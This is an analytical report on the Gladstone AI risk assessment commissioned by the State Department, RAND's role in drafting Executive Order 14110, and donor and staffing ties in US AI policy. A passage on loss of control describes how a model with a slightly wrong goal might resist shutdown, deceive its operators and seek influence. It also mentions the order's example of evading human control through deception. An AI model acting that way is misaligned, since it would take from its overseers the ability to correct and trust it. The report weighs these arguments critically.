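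Before the final plan, the bureau received a 2023 survey of AI technologies and research trends, with sections on risks and on the main companies. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) lists the survey in its bibliography as "Deliverable 2". Officials could therefore have read Gladstone's view of the dangers months before the final plan arrived on February 26, 2024. Gladstone published the plan on March 11, and Time got a copy in advance.

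### The argument

Harris and colleagues use "catastrophic" to describe any event up to and including human extinction. They define AGI as a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain.

The first danger Gladstone describes is weaponization risk, meaning that people could use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to control swarms of armed drones. In one example, somebody types a short command to crash the North American power grid, and the system's answer is good enough to work. No AI system could do this in 2024. Gladstone was extrapolating from rapid progress in AI, and from the fact that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply adapt it to a new purpose.

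A second adviser supported part of this claim. In the same month as the tender, the department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study AI and arms control. The board's report warned that AI would probably lower the barriers to developing biological and chemical weapons, as Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reported. AI systems have also become much better at exploiting software flaws since 2024, so the cyber part of the argument now relies less on extrapolation.

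Loss of control is harder to establish. The argument starts from the fact that developers cannot reliably choose the goals a model acquires in training. A very capable model would be good at finding ways to reach its goals, including ways its developers had not thought of. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources. A model with a slightly wrong goal could therefore have reason to resist shutdown, deceive its operators and gain influence, even if no one designed it to be hostile.

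Gladstone's full report supports its argument about loss of control with a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that in a class of simplified decision problems, the best strategy for most goals keeps many options open, and a system that has been switched off has none. However, the proof concerns ideal strategies in mathematical models, and a trained network may not follow anything like an ideal strategy. The report concedes that there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. This concession fits poorly with Jeremie Harris's remark to CNN that a "growing body of evidence" pointed toward uncontrollable AI.

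Gladstone AI argues that competition makes both dangers worse. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profit, each company has a strong reason to spend on bigger models and little reason to spend on anything that slows it down. Poor security would let a foreign government steal a model and turn it into a weapon, and rushed safety research would leave developers less able to control their own models. This part of the argument relies on ordinary commercial incentives rather than a theory about machine goals, and it is easier to check than the rest.

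### The action plan in sequence

The plan has five "lines of effort", which Gladstone wanted the government to carry out roughly in order. The first covers one to three years and relies on the executive branch. It would create an "AI Observatory" to keep the government informed, impose temporary safety rules on developers, set up a task force from several agencies to oversee those rules, and tighten controls on chips and other parts of the supply chain.

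The government would use the extra time to prepare. Agencies would train officials, define the warning signs of an AI emergency, and write contingency plans. They would also fund research on preventing misalignment and develop technical standards.

The longer-term part, from the fourth year on, would require action by Congress. A new Frontier AI Systems Administration would license the development and deployment of powerful models, and a liability law would add civil and criminal penalties and emergency powers. The United States would also seek a treaty, an international agency to check compliance, and a joint export control system with its allies.

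The most radical proposal is to set two compute thresholds. A company would need the agency's permission to train and deploy a model above the lower threshold, and training one above the higher threshold would be illegal. Gladstone left the figures to the agency but suggested, as an example, a ban starting just above the computation used for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The agency could raise the limit once there was good evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if someone found dangerous abilities in existing ones. The 2023 executive order on AI had also set a threshold, but only for reporting.

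Harris and colleagues explain such limits through "breakout time", a term from nuclear arms control that here means the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Their sample rules aim for 18 months for a model like GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. In its simplest form, breakout time is the total computation needed divided by the computation available per month. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a limit of roughly 10^24 a month would give 18 months. If better algorithms then halved the computation needed, the same hardware could train the model in nine months, and the regulator would have to halve the monthly limit to restore the 18-month breakout time.

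The authors wrote that progress in algorithms might eventually make it impractical to control AI by limiting access to computing power. The agency could then consider blocking publication of research on more efficient training, although they admitted that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. While chips remained the bottleneck, they wanted the government to explore granting export licenses only for chips with built-in monitoring of large training runs.

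Gladstone AI's report also said authorities should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail as a penalty. Anyone who has a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, can run the model and remove its safeguards. Edouard Harris told Time that open source was generally wonderful and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. The team's reason was that nobody can recall a published model, even if it later proves dangerous.

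Events have tested these proposals only partly. The largest models are now trained with far more computation than GPT-4, so a limit just above its level would have stopped them unless the agency had raised it several times. Companies have also published the weights of models much more capable than GPT-4. No catastrophe has followed, which suggests that the example threshold was too cautious for that generation of models. But this does not refute the argument about irreversibility, which gets stronger as the published models become more capable.

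### What anonymous interviews can support

The estimates that got the most attention came from interviews in which Gladstone asked AI experts at the leading laboratories for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and Gladstone called them informal and likely to be biased, according to Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

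One of the brothers later wrote on X that only "5-10" people had answered. He added that the 20 percent figure was something of an outlier, but that those working on the most advanced systems had always given higher numbers. Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* included this correction. CNN gave the range beside the figure of 200 interviews, so a reader could easily have thought that the range came from a large survey.

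No such incident happened in 2024, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, since even someone who estimated a 20 percent chance of an incident thought there was an 80 percent chance of none. The phrase "global and irreversible" is also vague enough that people might have been estimating different things.

Insiders are much better witnesses to what happens in their own workplaces. If several employees of an AI company say managers dismiss requests for better security, outsiders should take this seriously, and anonymity makes sense when the employees could lose their jobs. But the public can't tell how many people made each complaint, or whether they worked for the same company. One interviewee said publishing a particular forthcoming model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion might "break democracy". CNN did not name the person or the model, so outsiders can't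 check whether the prediction came true.

Insiders told Gladstone that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that later events had justified these fears. They listed attempts to trick OpenAI employees into giving up access, a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets, and a break-in that gave Chinese hackers a Microsoft encryption key. These cases make espionage against AI companies very credible, but none of them is a theft of model weights, so they do not confirm the insiders' claim.

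The interviewees were more accurate about the pace of progress. In February 2025, people at the leading companies told the brothers that AI wrote up to half of their code and would write 75 percent by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at those companies. A good record on near-term abilities is a reason to listen to insiders about the next model, but it is much weaker evidence that they can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

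### Who stood to gain

Gladstone briefed the bureau before the bureau decided that it needed a report, and then won the money to write it. The bureau had therefore learned about the problem from a future applicant. Telling officials about a danger is not improper, and agencies would miss new dangers if nobody outside did so. The notice's mention of misalignment closely matches the brothers' concerns, but there is no evidence that they helped to write the notice, and the term was already common in AI research. The founders responded to doubts about their independence by saying that the government needed technical advice from people outside the big technology companies and "groups with ideological biases", and that they saw no other organization offering it.

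Gladstone also had a commercial interest in one of its recommendations. One of the plan's five lines of effort includes educating officials about AI. Gladstone's main registered line of business is computer training, and Time called it a company that runs technical briefings on AI for government employees. It would have been an obvious supplier if an agency had followed the recommendation. Its commercial interest in the proposed AI Observatory is less clear. The SI Lab's *Gladstone AI*, a vendor profile, lists a Gladstone product with the same name, but that product helps officials search procurement contracts, while the proposed observatory would watch for dangerous AI.

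These interests are minor compared with the plan's main proposals. A company that wanted only to sell courses didn't need to propose a ban on large training runs, which was bound to annoy much of the industry. The brothers cited their startup background as evidence that they had no grudge against technology companies. A sincere prior conviction explains the report better than money does. The bureau could have balanced that conviction by paying a skeptic to write a second report on loss of control.

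Beall, who left Gladstone, launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety on March 11, the day the report came out. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. Beall wanted Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of 2024 and hoped to raise millions of dollars. The committee did not tell Time who had promised money.

A report commissioned by the State Department was useful publicity for that campaign. It is unclear when Beall decided to start the campaign, and the report's analysis may have been finished by then. Gladstone also intended to brief policymakers on measures in line with its plan. All three authors had therefore become advocates for recommendations the government had paid them to develop.

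### "Commissioned by" and "endorsed by"

According to a disclaimer on the plan's first page, Gladstone produced the document for the State Department's review, the authors are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government. The disclaimer was accurate, and Time quoted it. Such disclaimers are common on government-funded work.

The State Department did not answer Time's requests for comment. An official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report as part of its constant assessment of AI, but stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. A White House spokeswoman praised President Biden's executive order and repeated his call for Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. She endorsed none of Gladstone's proposals in the remarks CNN printed.

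The headlines were mostly accurate. Time wrote "Government-Commissioned Report Says" and CNN wrote "State Dept.-commissioned report warns". But they put "extinction-level" next to the name of a government and had no room to say that this was the worst case. An office in one bureau had offered $250,000 for a study, and no senior official had publicly agreed with it, yet the nonprofit Control AI said it was "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels".

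The State Department paid for the report before knowing what it would conclude, so the commission is evidence that someone there thought the question worth a modest sum, but not that they accepted the conclusions.

### Two critics

Greg Allen, who had co-written the 2017 Belfer Center report, was by now running an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. When Time gave him a summary of the proposal to ban large training runs, he called the ban "extremely unlikely to be adopted". Existing policy used thresholds to trigger transparency and other requirements, and he expected that approach to continue unless there was some outside shock.

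Allen partly sympathized with the worry about open models but asked whether developers would move to Europe. His own 2017 report had urged the government to prepare for catastrophic risk, so he objected only to the remedy. He has been right so far that the government would not adopt it, since no federal law prohibits training above a set amount of computation.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more skeptical of the report's diagnosis. He told Krietzberg that it contained "a lot of hype" along with real threats, and that AGI was still a long way off. He also thought that algorithmic bias and deepfakes deserved attention. Yet he liked the ideas for securing the supply chain and found value in all five lines of effort, though he doubted that any government could manage the international rules. His view that AGI was distant looks weaker after two and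 a half years of rapid progress. But he supported much of the plan despite that view, which shows that better security at AI companies is worth having whether AGI is near or far.

Krietzberg, who read the whole report, thought it asserted the evidence for loss of control without exploring it. The references in the public summary partly support this complaint. For the claim that AI is creating risks like those of weapons of mass destruction, the authors cite their own earlier survey, Turner's paper, a tweet by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These are reasonable sources for what worried people believed, but only Turner's paper is independent research, and it does not deal with weapons.

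### What the bureau and Congress did next

The report was supposed to inform a decision on whether to monitor AI as a proliferation risk. Time magazine asked the State Department what it had decided and got no answer. The bureau's later spending suggests that, in practice, it made AI part of its work.

On April 1, 2024, three weeks after publication, the fund that had sponsored the assessment offered $2 million to improve security at AI developers, according to HigherGov. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024) asked applicants to develop good practices for preventing theft and leaks, then test them at a company outside the United States. The aim was to keep advanced AI from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Later that year, the fund offered $4 million for work on AI models that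 design molecules, under the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2024). In 2026, after a change of administration and a reorganization, the U.S. Department of State offered another $4 million under the same title through the renamed Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

The security program is the most likely to have drawn directly on Gladstone's work. The same office paid for both, and poor security at AI companies was one of Gladstone's main findings. Three weeks is very little time to design a program in response to a report, but officials had already received the 2023 survey and attended the workshops. However, the notice doesn't mention Gladstone, and other people were also urging AI companies to protect their models. The bureau had also asked about misalignment in 2022, while the 2024 program's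 goals are all about theft, leaks and misuse. The office works on nonproliferation, so it may have used the part of the advice that fitted its job of keeping dangerous technology from people who would misuse it.

Measures elsewhere in government resemble Gladstone's plan more loosely. In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up a task force with defense, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for national security risks. Gladstone had also proposed an interagency task force, but to oversee binding safeguards. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of chips and of the most powerful models' weights. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, so it did not restrict publishing weights, the practice that worried Gladstone most. The department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced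 the same month, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, a milder version of the on-chip monitoring in Gladstone's plan.

The proposed licensing agency is even weaker evidence of Gladstone's influence. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested one to the Senate in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing body that September, five months before Gladstone delivered its plan. Ideas similar to other parts of the plan resurfaced in 2026, when lawmakers from both parties proposed letting the government shut down dangerous AI systems and leading scientists called for an international body to contain the risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Nothing ties these proposals to Gladstone, and by then lawmakers had plenty of reasons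 to act because of AI itself.

### The authors since 2024

Congress passed no AI safety law by Beall's deadline. He stayed in advocacy. In June 2025 he testified to a House committee on competition with China as head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI.

The Harris brothers spent a year on a second large study, completed in April 2025, of how the government might run a project to build superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, hackers with experience of government operations, and constitutional lawyers, and visited large data centers to look for weak points. In November 2024, while they were working on the study, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

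Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They warned that data centers depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage equipment, and that replacing them would take years. They wanted a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could control a superintelligent system alone.

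The emphasis changed considerably in fourteen months. Gladstone's 2024 report treated the race between companies as a cause of the danger and called for rules to slow it. In 2025 the brothers described a race with China that was "already on", and wrote that the government had to balance work on control against the need for speed. They still thought superintelligence might be impossible to control, and said that this should weigh heavily in national strategy. By then the Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order and cared more about American dominance in AI. The text does not show whether the brothers had changed their minds or were adapting to their readers.

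In June 2025 the Air Force gave Gladstone a three-year contract to modernize flight testing with AI, worth up to $4,999,999, or about twenty times the State Department award. The competition was open, but only one company bid, according to HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025). Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* (2025) shows that the Air Force placed a first order worth $570,000 on the day the contract began. A company can help the military use AI and still warn honestly about its dangers, but Gladstone should disclose this contract if another agency asks it for a risk assessment.

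## RAND, its donors and the 2023 executive order on AI

The government commissioned Gladstone AI's report but did not act on its main proposals. RAND probably had more effect on federal rules in the same period, without a commissioned report. Its staff helped the White House draft Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required AI companies to report to the government on how they trained, tested and guarded their most powerful models. Part of RAND's money for AI work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had long tried to persuade the government to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. When Biden signed the order, RAND's president was also a trustee with power over the board of Anthropic, one of the companies it would affect.

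### RAND's part in the drafting

Jason Matheny, the Belfer Center's client in 2017 and the founder of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became president of RAND. Jeff Alstott had managed research programs at IARPA and worked with Matheny in the White House before joining RAND as a senior information scientist. Both men had only recently left the White House when RAND helped with the order.

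The public evidence about the drafting is thin and mostly secondhand. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted a letter that Ted Cruz of Texas, then its senior Republican, sent to Matheny on September 13, 2024. Cruz relied on a December 2023 Politico article. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped with the draft, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico, however, had reported that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which covers safety and security.

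People at RAND confirmed that it helped with the order, and the dispute is about how much. RAND's drafts are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with the final text. Cruz wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" and asked it to explain that role in detail by September 27 and to name everyone who had advised on the order. He cited no contract for the drafting. The RAND contracts he listed were with the Department of Homeland Security, for research on false information. If RAND gave its help for free, the procurement rules on conflicts of interest did not apply.

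The White House had good reasons to accept such help, because few people could turn worries about AI into usable legal text and RAND had several of them. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the Belfer study, told a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023 that there had been a "dramatic shortage" of AI talent in government when he and Alstott left it. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the witnesses he understood about half of their recommendations. He thought it unrealistic to expect senators to work out the details and draft a bill, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

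### What section 4 required

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of the order deals with other matters, such as workers, civil rights and visas. The most important part of Section 4 was the reporting rules, but it also commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.

Biden based these rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. It gave two examples of weaponization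 risk: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating powerful cyberattacks. Its third example, evading human control through deception, is a form of loss of control, a risk that had rarely appeared in a presidential document before.

A developer had to report its training plans, its defenses against hackers and thieves, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

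Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty to report applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The duty also covered any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training and had fast enough internal connections. Such a cluster would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model up to the main threshold. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

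These rules only required companies to disclose information. They set no minimum standard for security or safety, and gave no official the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Anyone can check Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given Congress. He was referring to Alstott's testimony at the September 19 hearing, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The six recommendations below come from the written version, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Two of them concern gene synthesis, or making DNA to order, because Alstott feared that AI would help people design pathogens.

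| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs | Partial: no security standard, and no checks on American customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Developers of models above 10^26 operations report what protection they have | Same threshold, weaker duty |
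| Independent assessors examine models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their red-team tests | Weak: no independent assessment and no power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government share safety problems under a legal safe harbor | No such provision | None |
| Gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines check who their customers are | A federal framework encourages customer screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partial: reaches suppliers through their customers' grants |
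| Companies screen synthesized genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for pathogens | The same framework covers screening of sequences | Partial: the order sets no length |

Cruz was roughly right about the subjects but wrong about the substance, since five of the six subjects appear in section 4, each in a weaker form than Alstott proposed. The biggest difference is over independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and told the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, that the government could give a model "a green light or a red light", which amounts to licensing. If RAND had been free to write section 4 as it liked, it would presumably have included licensing, its most ambitious idea. Perhaps RAND did not propose it for the order, or White House lawyers doubted that a president could create a licensing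 system without Congress.

The order was also more lenient about computing clusters. Alstott suggested a reporting threshold of 10,000 advanced chips. The order set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision that developers commonly used for training.

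Cruz also described section 4 as a plan to control what Americans can see and share. There is little support for this in the text. The part on AI-generated content is mostly about finding ways to label and detect it, and the labeling guidance it orders applies to the government's own material.

### Ideas that were already in Washington

Most of these ideas were not unusual, so the similarity does not prove influence. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed an order on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers, and Biden's order explicitly built on it. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks. These promises included much of what Alstott proposed in his second, third and fourth recommendations.

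Before any witness spoke at the hearing, Romney listed several more proposals that people had suggested to him: a new agency for AI, a trial period in which experts would test each new generation of models before its release, and tracking where powerful chips went. DNA screening also had support outside RAND. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, favored it at the same hearing, and the order called for a framework that would draw on existing government guidance.

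The best evidence that the order drew directly on Alstott's testimony is the figure of 10^26, which appears in both. It is precise, and it was several times more computation than anyone had used to train a model. But Markus Anderljung and other researchers had already offered the same number as an example in a July 2023 paper on regulating advanced AI. If RAND staff were already working on the order in September, Alstott may also have taken the figure from a draft, whoever first put it there. The order's other figures, for biological models and for computing clusters, are not in his testimony.

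RAND's distinctive contribution was probably to turn familiar ideas into definitions, thresholds and deadlines that an agency could apply. That would be a real influence on the order, even if RAND invented none of its policies. Without the drafts, though, nobody can confidently attribute a particular clause to RAND.

There is less evidence that Alstott changed anyone's mind. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Alstott's message had landed with its intended audience, and quoted Romney as saying that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But the transcript shows that Romney had already called himself "more terrified" than hopeful about AI in his opening remarks, so the witnesses confirmed a view he already held.

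### The gifts from Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many people in the movement consider AI a threat to human survival.

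In April 2023 the foundation gave RAND $5.5 million, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He used it to start a training program in technology policy and a research fund for questions policymakers needed answered, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a page from the couple's foundation. Another $10 million followed in May for biosecurity, as Bordelon reported. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October, the month of the executive order. Matheny put part of it into RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China. Cruz's figure of $16 million for 2023 is the sum of the two AI gifts, and the biosecurity money brings the year's total to $26 million.

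The gifts continued after the controversy. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million and $2.5 million, again for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. It later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. The six AI gifts total $32 million.

RAND could have survived without this money, since its Homeland Security contract alone is worth up to $99 million a year on average. But as a contract research organization, RAND spends most of its time on questions its sponsors choose, and money that its president can spend freely lets it choose some questions itself. The gifts therefore probably mattered much more to RAND's work on AI than their share of its budget suggests.

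A RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the organization had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and that the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations about AI. The dates partly support this. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) warned a Senate committee about the technology on March 8, a month before the first of these gifts, and Matheny had published on human extinction in 2007. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his earlier work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House, so it already knew his record and had no need to influence his views.

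Hiday's assurance is about RAND's conclusions, but a donor can also affect which subjects an organization studies and how many people it assigns to them. RAND's formal safeguards are strongest for its research publications, which go through quality review and name their source of funding. Testimony is not a research publication, according to a note in Alstott's. The printed version of his testimony doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, although it describes RAND's policies on conflicts of interest and disclosure. He wrote in it that existing AI models could already assist biological attacks that would cause pandemics. In answer to Hassan, he said that RAND was still running an experiment to find out how large the risk was.

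The same gap applied to a proposal for licensing advanced AI that Alstott emailed on April 19, 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. RAND's views on AI reached officials that year mainly through testimony, a set of drafts for the White House and this unpublished proposal, while RAND's rules were mostly written for other kinds of documents.

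### Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

In September 2023 Anthropic named Matheny as one of the five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would gradually gain the power to choose most of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the members as "financially disinterested", and the trust's purpose is to make the company balance its investors' interests against the public's. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest. Matheny gave it up in December 2023 to avoid any potential conflict with RAND's policy work. Nine months later Cruz wrote to him that "you are one of five members", which was out of date.

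Matheny did hold the seat when Biden signed the order, though. He stood to gain no money from Anthropic's success, but he could still have cared about the company, and he had a responsibility for how it was run. A government agency would normally want to know this about anyone helping it write rules for that company. The White House may well have known, since Anthropic had announced the appointment publicly.

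Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both of the 2023 AI gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board at the time. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, told Bordelon that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any returns on his investment to charity. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

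These ties would matter most if the order had helped Anthropic against its competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the largest companies because few others could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Both were discussing stricter rules than the order's. Its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations covered developers who could afford enormous training runs, and a startup well below that level had nothing to report. Raji's argument becomes stronger as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies reach the threshold.

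A disagreement over licensing also weakens the theory that RAND was serving Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Alstott had been promoting a licensing plan since April, and called for something very similar in September.

### Staff on loan from Georgetown and Horizon

The second channel of influence was staffing. While at the White House, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI. CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

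The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records from a freedom-of-information request to describe how Georgetown lent Buchanan to the White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered his work there. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the center that made him a candidate for the job.

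The newspaper pointed out that Buchanan had helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep such limits. These facts are weak evidence that the company or its investors influenced him. Many people in both parties wanted the controls for national security reasons, and Anthropic's letter came after the policy. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring in academics with technical knowledge, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

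Open Philanthropy effectively created the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. Horizon paid the salaries of people who then worked in government offices and think tanks, so a donor's money paid for work inside government, unlike in Buchanan's case. By October 2023, according to Bordelon, current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, at RAND and CSET, and for four senators who were active on AI. Cruz noted in his letter that Matheny was on Horizon's board.

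Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO objected that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation that could benefit it, calling this "a conflict of interest." Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program had no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk, and did not send them to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Bordelon also found an August 2022 document in which the foundation said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, the foundation said that it valued "ideological diversity" and that candidates need not share any particular worldview.

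Stretton's rule would remove the conflict, but it would also stop most AI fellows from working on AI, which is what the offices wanted them for. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows came from. Disclosure would have few drawbacks and would let a senator judge a fellow's advice knowing who was paying for it.

In July 2024, Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask who had been carrying out the executive order, as the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House reported in April that they had met every deadline so far after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. In his letter to the National Science Foundation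 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he also said that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

Cruz did not show this. Existing employees could have taken on the extra work, as he recognized, and his main example, Moskovitz, was a donor with a stake in Anthropic, not an AI company. His point about records was better. Agencies do not have to report loans under the Act to the government's personnel office, so neither Cruz nor the administration could easily say how many borrowed people were working on AI, or who paid them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says Cruz later asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations lobbying on AI, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents.

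Donors other than those who worry about extinction had made similar arrangements before. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed one in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to CSET did not mean its funders had dictated anyone's opinions. The September 2023 hearing provides limited evidence that Open Philanthropy did not dictate CSET's conclusions. Murdick's center depended on the foundation far more than RAND did, yet he was the more skeptical witness. He told senators that the information needed to make dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, so other measures probably deserved higher priority than chatbots. He also said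 that nobody really knew how to build superintelligent AI, although he wanted the government to watch for signs of it.

A donor can change the outcome of a policy debate without interfering in the work it funds, by choosing which experts to support. Open Philanthropy paid for research by experts who were sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk from AI and helped them get jobs in Washington. It did so on a scale that few others matched, when officials had few AI experts of their own, so officials heard these views much more often than they otherwise would have. A donor who wanted the government to concentrate on bias or copyright could have done the same with experts who sincerely held that view.

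### What outlasted the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them, so the duty to report ended with the order.

Trump later revived parts of the idea. In December 2025 he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, one that would override conflicting state laws, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025). On June 2, 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier outline suggested 90 days,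 Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text rules out using the system to create mandatory licensing.

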